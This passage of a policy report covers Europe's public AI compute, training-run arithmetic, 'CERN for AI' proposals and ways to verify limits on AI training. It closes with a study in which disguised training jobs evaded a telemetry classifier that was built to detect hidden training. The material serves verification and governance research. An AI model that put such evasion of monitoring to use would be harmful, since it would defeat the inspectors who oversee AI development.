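| EuroHPC Fast Lane, limit | 50,000 | 7 × 10²² | 24 billion |
| Britain's AI Open Access, limit | 1.4 million | 2 × 10²⁴ | 130 billion |
| EuroHPC Large Scale, a year at MareNostrum 5's monthly cap | 4.1 million | 6 × 10²⁴ | 220 billion |
| India's award to Sarvam, estimated from its cost | 18 million | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 460 billion |

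Many developers now prefer to train a smaller model on much more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run. The imaginary company in Tallinn wanted to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, or 375 tokens per parameter. Its model is the same size as the one in the first row but needs 20 times as much computing to train.

A real training run suggests that the assumed speed is slightly optimistic. Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. At the assumed 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per GPU-hour, that would take about 26 million GPU-hours, but Meta reported about 31 million.

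### Whole machines

The next table shows how long a run would take if one team had a whole machine to itself. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, is the largest known AI data centre, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

| Training run | JUPITER (24,000 H100-equivalents) | Large gigafactory, phase 1 (40,000) | Large gigafactory, phase 2 (100,000) | Colossus 2 (1.5 million) |
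|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk | 12 days | 7 days | 3 days | 5 hours |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵, GPT-4 | 25 days | 15 days | 6 days | 10 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 4 months | 10 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶, Grok 4 | 20 months | 1 year | 5 months | 10 days |
| 10²⁷ | More than 3 years | 2 years | More than 9 months | 19 days |

So JUPITER could complete roughly one GPT-4-sized training run each month. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest private site in December 2025, a Microsoft site in Atlanta, could complete more than 20 a month. That site had about 370,000 H100-equivalents. At the speed assumed in the tables, it could complete about 18 a month, so the two methods roughly agree.

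A training run of nine months or more may be possible but unwise. Chips and training methods improve so quickly that a developer can do better by starting later with newer ones. For this reason, Epoch AI expects that training runs may stop getting longer after about 2027.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

No team gets all of JUPITER. EuroHPC's 2025 cap on industrial use comes to 15% of the machine's time, or about 3,600 H100-equivalents for all companies together. Even if one company won that entire share, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take 80 days, compared with 12 on the full machine.

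Hardware also fails. While training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop every half hour. Developers save copies of the model during training, so they lose only the work done since the last copy, but they need engineers who can restart the run quickly.

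Failed experiments use much more compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* points out that "training compute" normally means the final run alone. It puts OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2025 at about $9 billion. At three dollars per GPU-hour, that would buy 3 billion GPU-hours, as much as JUPITER could supply in 14 years. A public award that is only just large enough for a training run therefore leaves no compute for the experiments needed to learn how to do it well.

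The tables cover pre-training but not reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model generates many answers to set problems and is trained to do more of what produced the good ones. Generating answers takes a lot of computing, and chips usually run it less efficiently than pre-training. Developers have relied heavily on this stage since late 2024, when OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models.

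Newer chips can shorten a run because they do 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic faster, if the developer can train at that precision without harming the model. But EuroHPC's scoring method credits bidders for 4-bit speed whether or not users can train with it. In the earlier example, a chip twice as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic counted as 2.8 H100s. A gigafactory with 100,000 H100-equivalents by EuroHPC's measure would have about 71,000 by Epoch AI's, and the run of 10²⁷ operations would take more than 13 months.

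### How far ahead the private companies are

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure. Newer models have probably used more compute. The training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace the largest run would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ operations by November 2026.

That extrapolation is uncertain because developers rarely publish their figures, and the trend is not smooth. Epoch AI believes OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. It is safer to treat Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ as a minimum for the current record. Even that minimum is 20 times what Sarvam's award could provide.

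The number of chips each company has is better documented. By Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic 1.2 million and Meta's AI lab 1 million. SpaceXAI had the fewest of the five developers compared, with 615,000. The seven planned gigafactories would have a total of 600,000 at their minimum phase 2 sizes.

The public sector used to have a much larger share of AI supercomputing capacity. Epoch AI found that the private sector's share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the public share in 2025 at below 20%. Public machines grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while private ones grew by 2.7.

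Even 20% overstates how much researchers can apply for. The figure comes from a database of known supercomputers, and companies tend to disclose their machines less often than governments do. It also includes government laboratories that do not take outside applications. A better comparison is with all the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. JUPITER's capacity is 0.15% of that. EuroHPC's machines together have very roughly 40,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25%. Adding Isambard-AI, NAIRR's federal machines and every chip on India's portal, with each Indian chip generously counted as an H100, brings the total to about 0.5%.

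Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Government-backed "sovereign AI" projects made up around 15% of NVIDIA's AI sales that year, but Epoch AI notes that companies appear to own most of those projects.

JUPITER's position in the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers, can overstate its standing in AI. It came fifth in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The TOP500 tests machines on high-precision arithmetic, which matters more for simulations than for AI, and most owners of large AI clusters don't enter. Colossus 2 has more than 60 times JUPITER's AI capacity.

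### Models that teams have trained on public machines

The most ambitious finished example in Europe is Apertus. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025, after training it on Alps, a Swiss national machine outside EuroHPC. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. At six operations per parameter per token, that took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 4.4 million H100 GPU-hours. This is slightly more than a EuroHPC Large Scale project could get from MareNostrum 5 in a year.

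In its developers' tests, Apertus came close to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in general language understanding but was weaker in factual knowledge. Meta had released Llama 3.1 more than a year earlier. Unlike Meta, the Swiss team published its training data and methods, so other researchers can study how the model was made. A university may value this more than slightly higher test scores.

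EuroHPC's best-known attempt to produce large models began with the Large AI Grand Challenge, in which four start-ups shared 8 million GPU-hours. Each winner had a year to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*. One of them, the Latvian language-technology company Tilde, used its 2 million hours on LUMI to train TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. Tilde reported that the model predicted text in most of these languages better than open models of similar size. TildeOpen is a base model, so developers have to adapt it before people can use it as an assistant.

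TildeOpen was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10²³ operations. At the assumed speed, H100s would need 250,000 GPU-hours for this, an eighth of Tilde's award. LUMI's chips are slower than H100s, and the award also had to cover tests and mistakes. A GPU-hour on an older public machine can therefore produce much less than the tables suggest.

India's clearest example is Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, released in early 2026. It is a "mixture of experts", a model split into many parts, only a few of which are used for each token. About 10 billion of its parameters are active at a time, and the rule of six applies only to those. Sarvam trained it on about 12 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 7 × 10²³ operations, a ninth as many as Apertus needed. In Sarvam's own tests, it did about as well on several tasks as GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI open-weight model of similar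 size.

That pre-training run would need about 500,000 GPU-hours, or 3% of the nearly 18 million that Sarvam's award could provide. Some of the rest presumably went to a smaller model, reinforcement learning and experiments, and some may be for the larger model that the ministry is now backing. The size of an award is therefore a poor guide to the size of the model trained with it.

EuroHPC has also given computing time to projects that try to train one model across several supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *Federated Core Training of Large Language Models* describes an award of 600,000 node-hours on Leonardo for a 27-billion-parameter model. Each Leonardo node has four chips, each about a third as fast as an H100, so the award equals around 800,000 H100 GPU-hours. EuroHPC JU's *Joint Proof of Concept* describes a follow-up with 800,000 node-hours on LUMI to train a planned 32-billion-parameter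 model together with the University of Turin.

In this kind of "federated" training, each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites combine their changes from time to time. If this works well at scale, a project could combine small shares of many machines. All of EuroHPC's roughly 40,000 H100-equivalents could then complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks. In practice it would take longer, because connections between cities are far slower than those inside a supercomputer. Other users would also have to stop work during the run.

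### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

In February 2026 the European Commission and EuroHPC launched a more ambitious contest, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, to choose one team to train an open model with more than 400 billion parameters. In June the Commission announced that EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, had won (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The model is to cover all 24 official EU languages and perform "at the forefront of global AI capabilities".

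Domyn has experience at this scale, with earlier models of 263 billion and 355 billion parameters, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year, according to the same article.

If the total is about 40,000 H100-equivalents, 2.5% of it is 1,000 chips, which supply 8.8 million GPU-hours in a year, enough for 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the percentage applies only to the EU's share of the machines, these figures are roughly half as large.

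Training a conventional model with 400 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the whole prize would provide. This helps explain why EuroHPC JU (2026) encouraged entrants to use a mixture of experts. Training one with 40 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2.5 million GPU-hours. This would leave EUROPA more than two thirds of its hours for experiments and reinforcement learning.

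So the contest's target is achievable, but the number of parameters is weak evidence of whether the model will be at the frontier. Even if EUROPA used the entire prize for one training run, it would use less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and about a fortieth of what xAI used for Grok 4. The model should still be much stronger than GPT-4 because training methods have improved. But the leading companies have those methods too, along with far more chips, so EUROPA would need an unusually good idea to match them.

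### What gigafactories would change

If one team received the public buyers' whole share of a large phase 1 gigafactory for a year, it could perform 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than four times what EUROPA's prize allows. At €2 an hour, that share is about 4,600 H100-equivalents. But 40% of the public time is meant for ready-made services, and the EU and several governments will divide the rest among many users, so a publicly funded project is more likely to get about 10²⁵ operations.

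A company that rented an entire large phase 1 facility would need a year to match Grok 4's training run, or five months in phase 2. China already has a data centre about the size of a medium phase 2 gigafactory. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion.

The first gigafactories will open in mid-2028 at the earliest. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest would by then reach 6 × 10²⁸ operations, about 60 times what a large gigafactory could do in nine months at its full minimum size. Epoch AI doubts that the leading companies can keep expanding so fast, because they will run out of other people's chips to take over and then depend on how many new ones the world can make. If training runs grew threefold a year instead, the largest would still be about 14 times what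 the gigafactory could do.

A gigafactory could train a model with as much compute as the largest models of two or three years earlier. No public machine in Europe can do that today within a reasonable time. Such a run would need most of the facility's chips for months, and the team running it would almost certainly be a commercial customer.

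## What would a "CERN for AI" be, and would it make AI safer?

Gigafactories will sell computing time to many customers. A "CERN for AI" would usually be a single institution with its own researchers, its own machines and a mission that governments set. Beyond that, people who use the name have at least four different things in mind:

- a laboratory for the basic science of AI;
- a centre for research on AI safety;
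- a developer of frontier models that could compete with American and Chinese companies;
- one worldwide project that would take over the most advanced work from everyone else.

The proposals also differ on which countries may join, how much the institution would publish, and, probably most important for safety, whether companies could keep developing frontier models alongside it.

### What the EU has built under the name

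Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". The Commission has since described two of its programmes, the gigafactories and AI for Science, as "akin to a CERN for AI". AI for Science here means a set of research grants under Horizon Europe.

Hoos and Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, complained in the news outlet Science Business that the Commission was "playing with words". They list six attributes that made CERN successful, and the gigafactories lack most of them. CERN rests on a treaty and takes only public money, whereas the gigafactories will be mostly private. CERN's funding lasts for decades, but most of the EU's money for gigafactories is not yet secure. CERN also brings scientists to one place for months or years, and they take home what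 they learn. The gigafactories will be spread across Europe, and their users can log in from anywhere.

The complaint is fair about the gigafactories but less fair about EuroHPC's older programmes, because the Regular and Extreme Scale modes choose projects on scientific merit, much as CERN does. But EuroHPC lacks a large scientific staff with a common research programme. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge comes closest to a joint European model, but it lends machines for a year to a consortium led by one company.

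### A laboratory for science or safety

Hoos and Irgens want EU countries and like-minded states to found a single research centre with the six attributes. They are mainly concerned that Europe depends on AI from elsewhere, although European scientists did much of the research behind it. They compare this situation with the years after 1945, when physicists were leaving Europe for the United States.

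Chatham House describes a narrower institution that would study safety and might not build AI systems. It could produce things that many developers need but no company has much reason to pay for, such as robustness tests, auditing tools, and datasets for finding harmful bias. It could also negotiate access to several companies' models and compare them, which no single company can do.

That access is the weak point, because the centre would probably not own the most capable models and would depend on what companies chose to share, unless a law obliged them to share more. Its researchers would also work further from the people who build the models, and might hear of a problem months later. Companies could object that the centre would need copies of their models for some tests, and that each copy would increase the risk of theft.

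### The Centre for Future Generations' European institution

The most detailed European plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a European institution would cost €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) then set out how to organise it.

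The yearly cost would be roughly eight times what CERN's members pay. By EuroHPC's minimum estimate, €25 billion would pay for five or six gigafactories, or about half a million H100-equivalents, a third of what Colossus 2 has now. The total is close to the expected cost of the EU's seven gigafactories, but the institution would rely far more on public money. It would need most of its funding upfront, mainly from the EU and member governments.

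Its mission would be to make general-purpose AI trustworthy. At least a quarter of its spending on computing and staff would go to basic research, such as studying what happens inside a model and developing designs with mathematical guarantees. Other programmes would train large models, apply them to problems such as running power grids, and develop hardware. The proposed working methods come from ARPA, the American agency that created the internet's forerunner. A programme director would have three months to refine a plan and defend it before independent experts, then wide freedom to run the programme for five to seven years.

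The institution would have two security tiers. Most lower-tier programmes would involve universities and companies across Europe. Upper-tier programmes would use in-house teams, with very little outside collaboration. A team that trained a model to find software flaws would belong in the upper tier, because attackers could use its results.

Three boards would oversee the work:

- The Member Representative Board would have one political representative per country and possibly one from the Commission. It would appoint the executive director, admit members and approve major decisions on training and releasing models. Votes would depend partly on how much each country paid.
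- The Mission Alignment Board, made up of independent experts, would audit whether the institution was keeping to its purpose, and would publish parts of its findings.
- The Scaling and Deployment Board, also independent, would advise on larger models and audit the safety rules.

Companies could advise but would have no vote. The founding members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Countries that joined later as partial members would pay less and stay out of the upper tier. The institution would publish the weights of its early models. As models became more dangerous, it would license the weights to vetted companies, and in extreme cases it would keep the weights private and sell only access to the model.

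Petropoulos and colleagues chose EuroHPC's legal form because a treaty would take too long. EuroHPC started work ten months after the Commission proposed it, but it has struggled to hire specialists and had only 36 staff in 2023. Similar hiring problems would be a serious handicap for an institution competing with AI companies for researchers. By Hoos and Irgens's criteria, the Petropoulos plan is not a true CERN either, since it has no treaty and accepts private money.

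### A partnership of middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford memo, looks beyond Europe and addresses what it calls "bridge powers", countries that have good researchers and some chips but cannot keep up with the frontier alone. Its 29 contributors include Hoos and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned of catastrophic risks.

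The memo recommends a joint developer mainly to protect countries' independence. A country that relies on American or Chinese models could lose access to them or have its data copied, while one that avoids them could fall behind economically and militarily. National champions would each have to build the same expensive infrastructure. The memo's economic reasoning is sound, because training a model costs the same for one country or twenty, although the cost of running it grows with the number of users. The memo projects that the leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. Ten countries splitting that equally would pay about $2 billion each.

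The partnership would have a few core sites and share the cost of having experts label training data. Members' companies would adapt the joint model for particular uses. The partnership could not match the largest companies' spending, so it would bet on new methods, especially ones that make models more reliable.

Two of the memo's arguments for feasibility are too optimistic. According to the memo, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left those countries decades ago and may not want to return. The memo also predicted five gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. None is likely to open that early, and commercial customers will probably use most of the computing time.

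### Brundage's merger

The plan in Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, would merge the leading developers' efforts instead of adding another. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, imagines a small coalition of companies and countries that grows as it takes four steps:

1. Build chips and data centres so secure that nobody can steal a model from them or tamper with it.
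2. Pool safety research, and agree on a plan for making models more capable.
3. Combine computing power, engineers and trade secrets to develop AI well beyond human ability.
4. Share the benefits around the world, often through weaker versions of the models.

The order matters because if the companies pooled their secrets before they had secure data centres, a single theft could give a reckless group everything. In the second step, each company's experts would attack the others' models to find flaws, which competitors rarely allow today.

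Brundage's plan would put the technology in one project but share control of it. Governments and the public would help decide how much risk to accept, and randomly chosen citizens might settle some questions. The plan leaves other questions open, including military use and how companies would make money from what they contributed. Brundage is not certain it is the right plan, and thinks it has so little support mainly because no one has worked it out in detail.

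### The Intelsat model

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research group Forethought, uses a commercial technology as its model rather than a scientific one. The United States and its allies founded the Intelsat consortium in 1964 to run satellites for international telephone calls and television. Forethought sees a parallel with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically important mental work.

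Intelsat's members invested and voted in proportion to their use of the system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5%, so some European countries had to agree. Private contractors built the satellites. The first was launched in 1965, and the system reached every continent by 1969. The United States had promised to renegotiate in return for quick agreement on favourable terms, and the new terms of 1973 capped its share at 40%.

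Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work in progress, applies this to AI. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would forbid frontier training outside the project. Non-members that stopped such training would receive shares and cheap access to the models, while non-members that did not stop would lose all trade in AI products.

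The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the eight other founders would hold 15% between them, and further countries and companies would hold the rest. The United States could therefore settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the support of two thirds of the founders. The United States could block any of these decisions, and so could any four of the other founders.

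Forethought adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to seize the project. Half of the data centres would be in other member countries, and the leaders of every founding country could shut all of them down. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and using the weights would require the consent of six of the nine founders.

### MAGIC, a single worldwide project

The most restrictive proposal is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs above a set number of operations and restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to countries that refused to join or broke the rules. *Taking control* (2023) also makes MAGIC responsible for preventing illegal development.

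The facility would be cut off from the internet and perhaps located in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its scientists would undergo strict background checks and promise not to do similar work after leaving. They would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs whose limits they could prove. If they could not show that a design was safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. All members would share the results, starting with narrow scientific uses such as new medicines.

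Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which takes about 700,000 GPU-hours on H100s. GPT-4 had already used 21 times as much. The limit would outlaw Apertus, the Swiss universities' open model, which used six times the permitted amount, and Britain's largest public awards are big enough to exceed it. MAGIC would need to lower the limit as better methods achieved more with the same computing. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately set aside whether governments would accept any of this.

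The table compares the seven proposals.

| Proposal | Purpose | Members | Openness | Could companies still develop frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIRNE's laboratory | AI science, European independence | EU countries and like-minded states | Not settled | Yes |
| Safety research centre | Tests, tools and research for safer AI | As many countries as possible | Open, apart from companies' models | Yes |
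| European institution | Trustworthy general-purpose models | Europe and Canada at first | Open at first, less so as risks grow | Yes |
| Middle-power partnership | Competitive models, independence | Countries other than the United States and China | Founders decide, probably by licence | Yes |
| Company merger | One leading project that puts safety first | A growing group of companies and countries | Open about its rules, secret weights | Yes, but the leading ones would join over time |
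| Intelsat for AGI | AGI under allied control | The United States and eight allies, then others | Secret weights | Only as the project's contractors, in member countries |
| MAGIC | One safe worldwide developer | Every country that signs | Only results that pass a safety check | No |

### Would pooling slow the race?

Supporters who see a CERN for AI as a safety measure claim that it would reduce racing, pay for research that companies neglect, and put frontier work under shared oversight.

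Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that developers who badly want to be first will take time and money away from safety research, keep more secrets and loosen their own restraints. The least cautious developer may then determine what happens to everyone.

Brundage argues that a "CERN for AI" could make AI safer by giving developers "breathing room". Suppose three companies are each two months ahead of the next. If the leader spends six months making a model safe, it drops to last place. If the three merged and their nearest rival was a year behind, the merged project could spend those six months on safety and still be six months ahead.

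But this works only if the project replaces its competitors. The European institution and the middle-power partnership would leave every American and Chinese company in place. While these projects were years behind, they would give the leaders no reason to slow down or speed up. They would add most to the race if they caught up, because the frontier would then have one more developer. Petropoulos and colleagues hope instead for a "race to the top", in which a careful public developer sets an example. That could happen if the developer showed that reliable models sell better, but there is little evidence yet that a trailing developer can change how the leaders behave.

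Projects that would replace private development need powers that no state has granted. The American government would have to stop several of the world's richest companies from training frontier models independently. It gave up much less for Intelsat, which it planned before any company had a global satellite business, partly to keep the telephone company AT&T from gaining a monopoly. Enforcement would also be harder than Hausenloy and colleagues assumed in 2023. They expected cloud companies to refuse oversized training runs, but Google, Meta and SpaceXAI train models in their own data centres, so they would have to police themselves.

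An alliance could start the race it was meant to prevent. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but they warn that it may feel forced to if Americans keep talking about a race. An allied project that openly sought a commanding lead would give China a stronger reason to try. Forethought admits that a project without China could lead to racing or conflict, and proposes to reduce that danger by inviting China to join later and offering benefits to countries that stay out. It also accepts that much larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for more control over the final stages, which is a bad trade if the members later disagree about when to slow down.

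Any monopoly would also be temporary. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A single project could still provide extra time, but that would help only if the project used it to solve the safety problem.

### Would it fund neglected research?

This claim is much easier to defend. If the European institution spent its full budget, the quarter reserved for basic research would be at least €7.5 billion over three years. Even a small fraction of that would pay for far more safety research than university teams can do with the computing hours they win today.

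Not all of the money would make AI safer, though. Petropoulos and colleagues count work on better reasoning as basic research, and a model that reasons more reliably is also more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues see the same problem with safer designs, because a method that gets the same performance from a smaller, easier-to-control model could also make the largest models more powerful if other developers adopted it. They therefore propose checking research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. That would make a public laboratory less useful to everyone outside it.

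Safety research doesn't require a frontier developer either. Britain's AI Security Institute and Geodesic Research have used Isambard-AI to produce useful results with fairly small models. Researchers need access to the most capable models to study questions that arise only in those models, but a law or contract could provide that access for much less than €30 billion. A public developer would have its own models to study, but if they were two years behind the frontier, they might not show the behaviour that worried people most.

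### Who would be in charge?

Shared oversight is attractive because everyone bears some of the risk of a dangerous model, while a company's directors answer mainly to its shareholders. A project with many members is also less likely than a single government to use powerful AI to entrench one leader. But the oversight covers only what the project does. The boards proposed by the Centre for Future Generations could delay a European model but could not stop an American company from releasing a more dangerous one.

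The overseers may also have mixed motives. Petropoulos and colleagues want the institution to strengthen Europe's economy from its first day, and the governments that would pay for it would have the final say on releasing its models. The two expert boards could warn the governments, partly in public, but could not overrule them. The proposed Responsible Governance Plan is a sensible protection because it would set out in advance what extra checks apply when models reach certain levels of ability. Governments that ignored a warning would then be breaking an earlier promise, instead of making up the rules under pressure.

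Forethought's draft could delay renegotiation for too long. America's allies accepted its control of Intelsat because they could renegotiate within a decade, and satellites changed little between 1965 and 1973. The AGI project's interim terms could last until five years after it had built AGI, or until 2045 if that came first. By then the members would already have made the most important decisions. The draft's examples of major decisions include a model's basic goals, its deployment and the release of its weights, but not the start of a larger training run. Unless the members added that to the list, the United States could decide alone to start one.

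Bureaucracy could also make a shared project less safe. Forethought lists incompetence among the ways an international project could lose control of AI, and Brundage worries about voting rules that let a member slow down the shared project while running a secret one. A larger membership makes it harder for one country to abuse the project but gives spies more ways to infiltrate it.

### Does the idea distract from binding limits?

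Some campaigners for international limits on AI think governments should drop the idea of a CERN for AI. They believe that catastrophic risks may be only a few years or even months away, and that the main obstacle to safety is weak enforcement and political will, not a lack of research. If they are right, the politically realistic version, a new laboratory that trails the leading companies, would do little for safety. A merger of the leading companies combined with a pause might do a great deal, but the companies would almost certainly refuse. A safety research centre could not make anyone stop if it discovered a danger.

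These critics want governments to set "red lines", binding limits that no developer may cross, and then to create an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy. They point out that countries first agreed in general terms to protect the ozone layer, in the Vienna Convention, and later added detailed controls through the Montreal Protocol.

Limits on frontier training and a joint project can support each other. The Future of Life Institute (2024) proposed both at once. Countries would have to accept verifiable rules before they could import large numbers of chips, frontier training would take place in one shared facility, and an inspection agency would supervise the release of the facility's models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also combines an inspection agency with an allied development project, and Hausenloy and colleagues regard inspection as a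 complement to MAGIC. A joint project can make a limit easier to accept because a country that gives up frontier training gets access to the shared models in return.

An inspection agency also needs research. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals rely on tools that are not yet good enough, such as chips that record how much computing they have done. The European institution's hardware programme would work on such tools. So critics who say research is not the main obstacle understate its importance, even if a lack of political will is the larger obstacle.

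The reply assumes a whole package that no government is offering. The EU is paying for gigafactories and a model-building contest, and neither depends on an agreement to limit AI anywhere. If officials present these as safety measures, the critics are right to object. Their argument is much weaker against a modest safety research centre, which would cost little and compete with nobody, and could design the tests that inspectors would use.

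Red lines would also be hard to agree on, because the United States and China would have to consent, but they would restrict companies less. A company that accepts a limit on certain dangerous models can keep the rest of its business, whereas MAGIC or an Intelsat for AGI would end its independent work at the frontier. A government that cares mainly about safety should therefore try for limits and a research centre first. It would have to justify a €30 billion developer mostly on economic grounds or as a way to depend less on other countries.

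## Could shared compute help verify rules on AI development?

Limits on AI training, such as the red lines that some campaigners prefer to a CERN for AI, work only if each government can check that the others obey them. Shared computing centres might help because they already record who used their chips and for how long, and their operators are separate from the people who train the models.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. A verifier must check that the training runs a developer declares follow the rules, and make sure that nobody is doing undeclared runs, either in data centres it knows about or in hidden ones. The paper considers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, which covers frontier models and excludes small users.

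For any group of chips, the verifier therefore needs to establish four things:

| What the verifier must establish | Main methods | What a shared centre already has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which chips exist, and who has them | Chip register, site inspection | Purchase records for its own machines | Any view of chips elsewhere |
| How much computing a project used | Usage records | The award and a log of hours used | The project's hours at other sites |
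| What kind of work it was | Readings of power, memory and network traffic | The project proposal and some monitoring data | A proven way to catch a false description |
| Whether the declared run is the real one | Saved snapshots that inspectors can re-run, secure hardware | The final report, sometimes an audit | The training data, code and earlier versions of the model |

### Which chips exist

A chip register would list every advanced AI chip and its current owner. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes starting at the factories, because fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make such chips at the time. Each chip would carry a permanent number, and if one went missing, its last recorded holder would have to account for it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, suggests that reports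 from six companies would be enough for a first version: NVIDIA, its manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded message and timing the reply, which would arrive slightly late if smugglers had moved the chip from Europe to China.

The United States tried a coarser approach, described in *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). A 2023 executive order required companies to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. The government rescinded the order in January 2025.

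Shared centres add little to verification. An inspector could count the chips in Finland's LUMI supercomputer in a few days, but LUMI is already publicly known. The difficult part is finding the owners of the millions of chips that manufacturers sold before any register existed.

### How much computing a project used

Heim and colleagues call this "compute accounting". In its simplest form, the operator multiplies the number of chips by the hours the customer had them and by the speed of each chip. Cloud companies already keep these figures for billing, and a customer can hardly falsify them. A more precise method uses readings of how busy each chip was. Both methods give an upper limit on the compute used in any single training run, because the customer may have left some chips idle or used them for something else.

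Shared centres are well suited to this kind of accounting. EuroHPC's draft hosting agreement requires traceable records of each machine's use, and India pays its subsidy by the hour. The centres also have a proposal for each project, written before the work began, that explains why it needs so many hours. A cloud company usually has no such document. An inspector can compare the proposal with the usage log and the final report, and ask about any differences. NAIRR would be harder to inspect because its records are spread among universities, federal laboratories and donors.

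### What kind of work the chips did

When chips train a large model, they calculate at high power, then draw less while they exchange results, in a steady cycle that repeats roughly once a second. Chips running a model to answer users' questions have no such cycle. Three studies in 2026 tested whether an inspector could use differences like this to recognise training.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA chips provide every second, including power, temperature and memory use. The researchers ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of chip and built a classifier that correctly separated training from other work 98.2% of the time. Over five rounds, they then invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to recognise them. In the last round, the disguises exploited knowledge of how the classifier worked,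 and it caught only 43–87% of them when it had not been trained on that type of disguise. Training spread over several chips was harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it.

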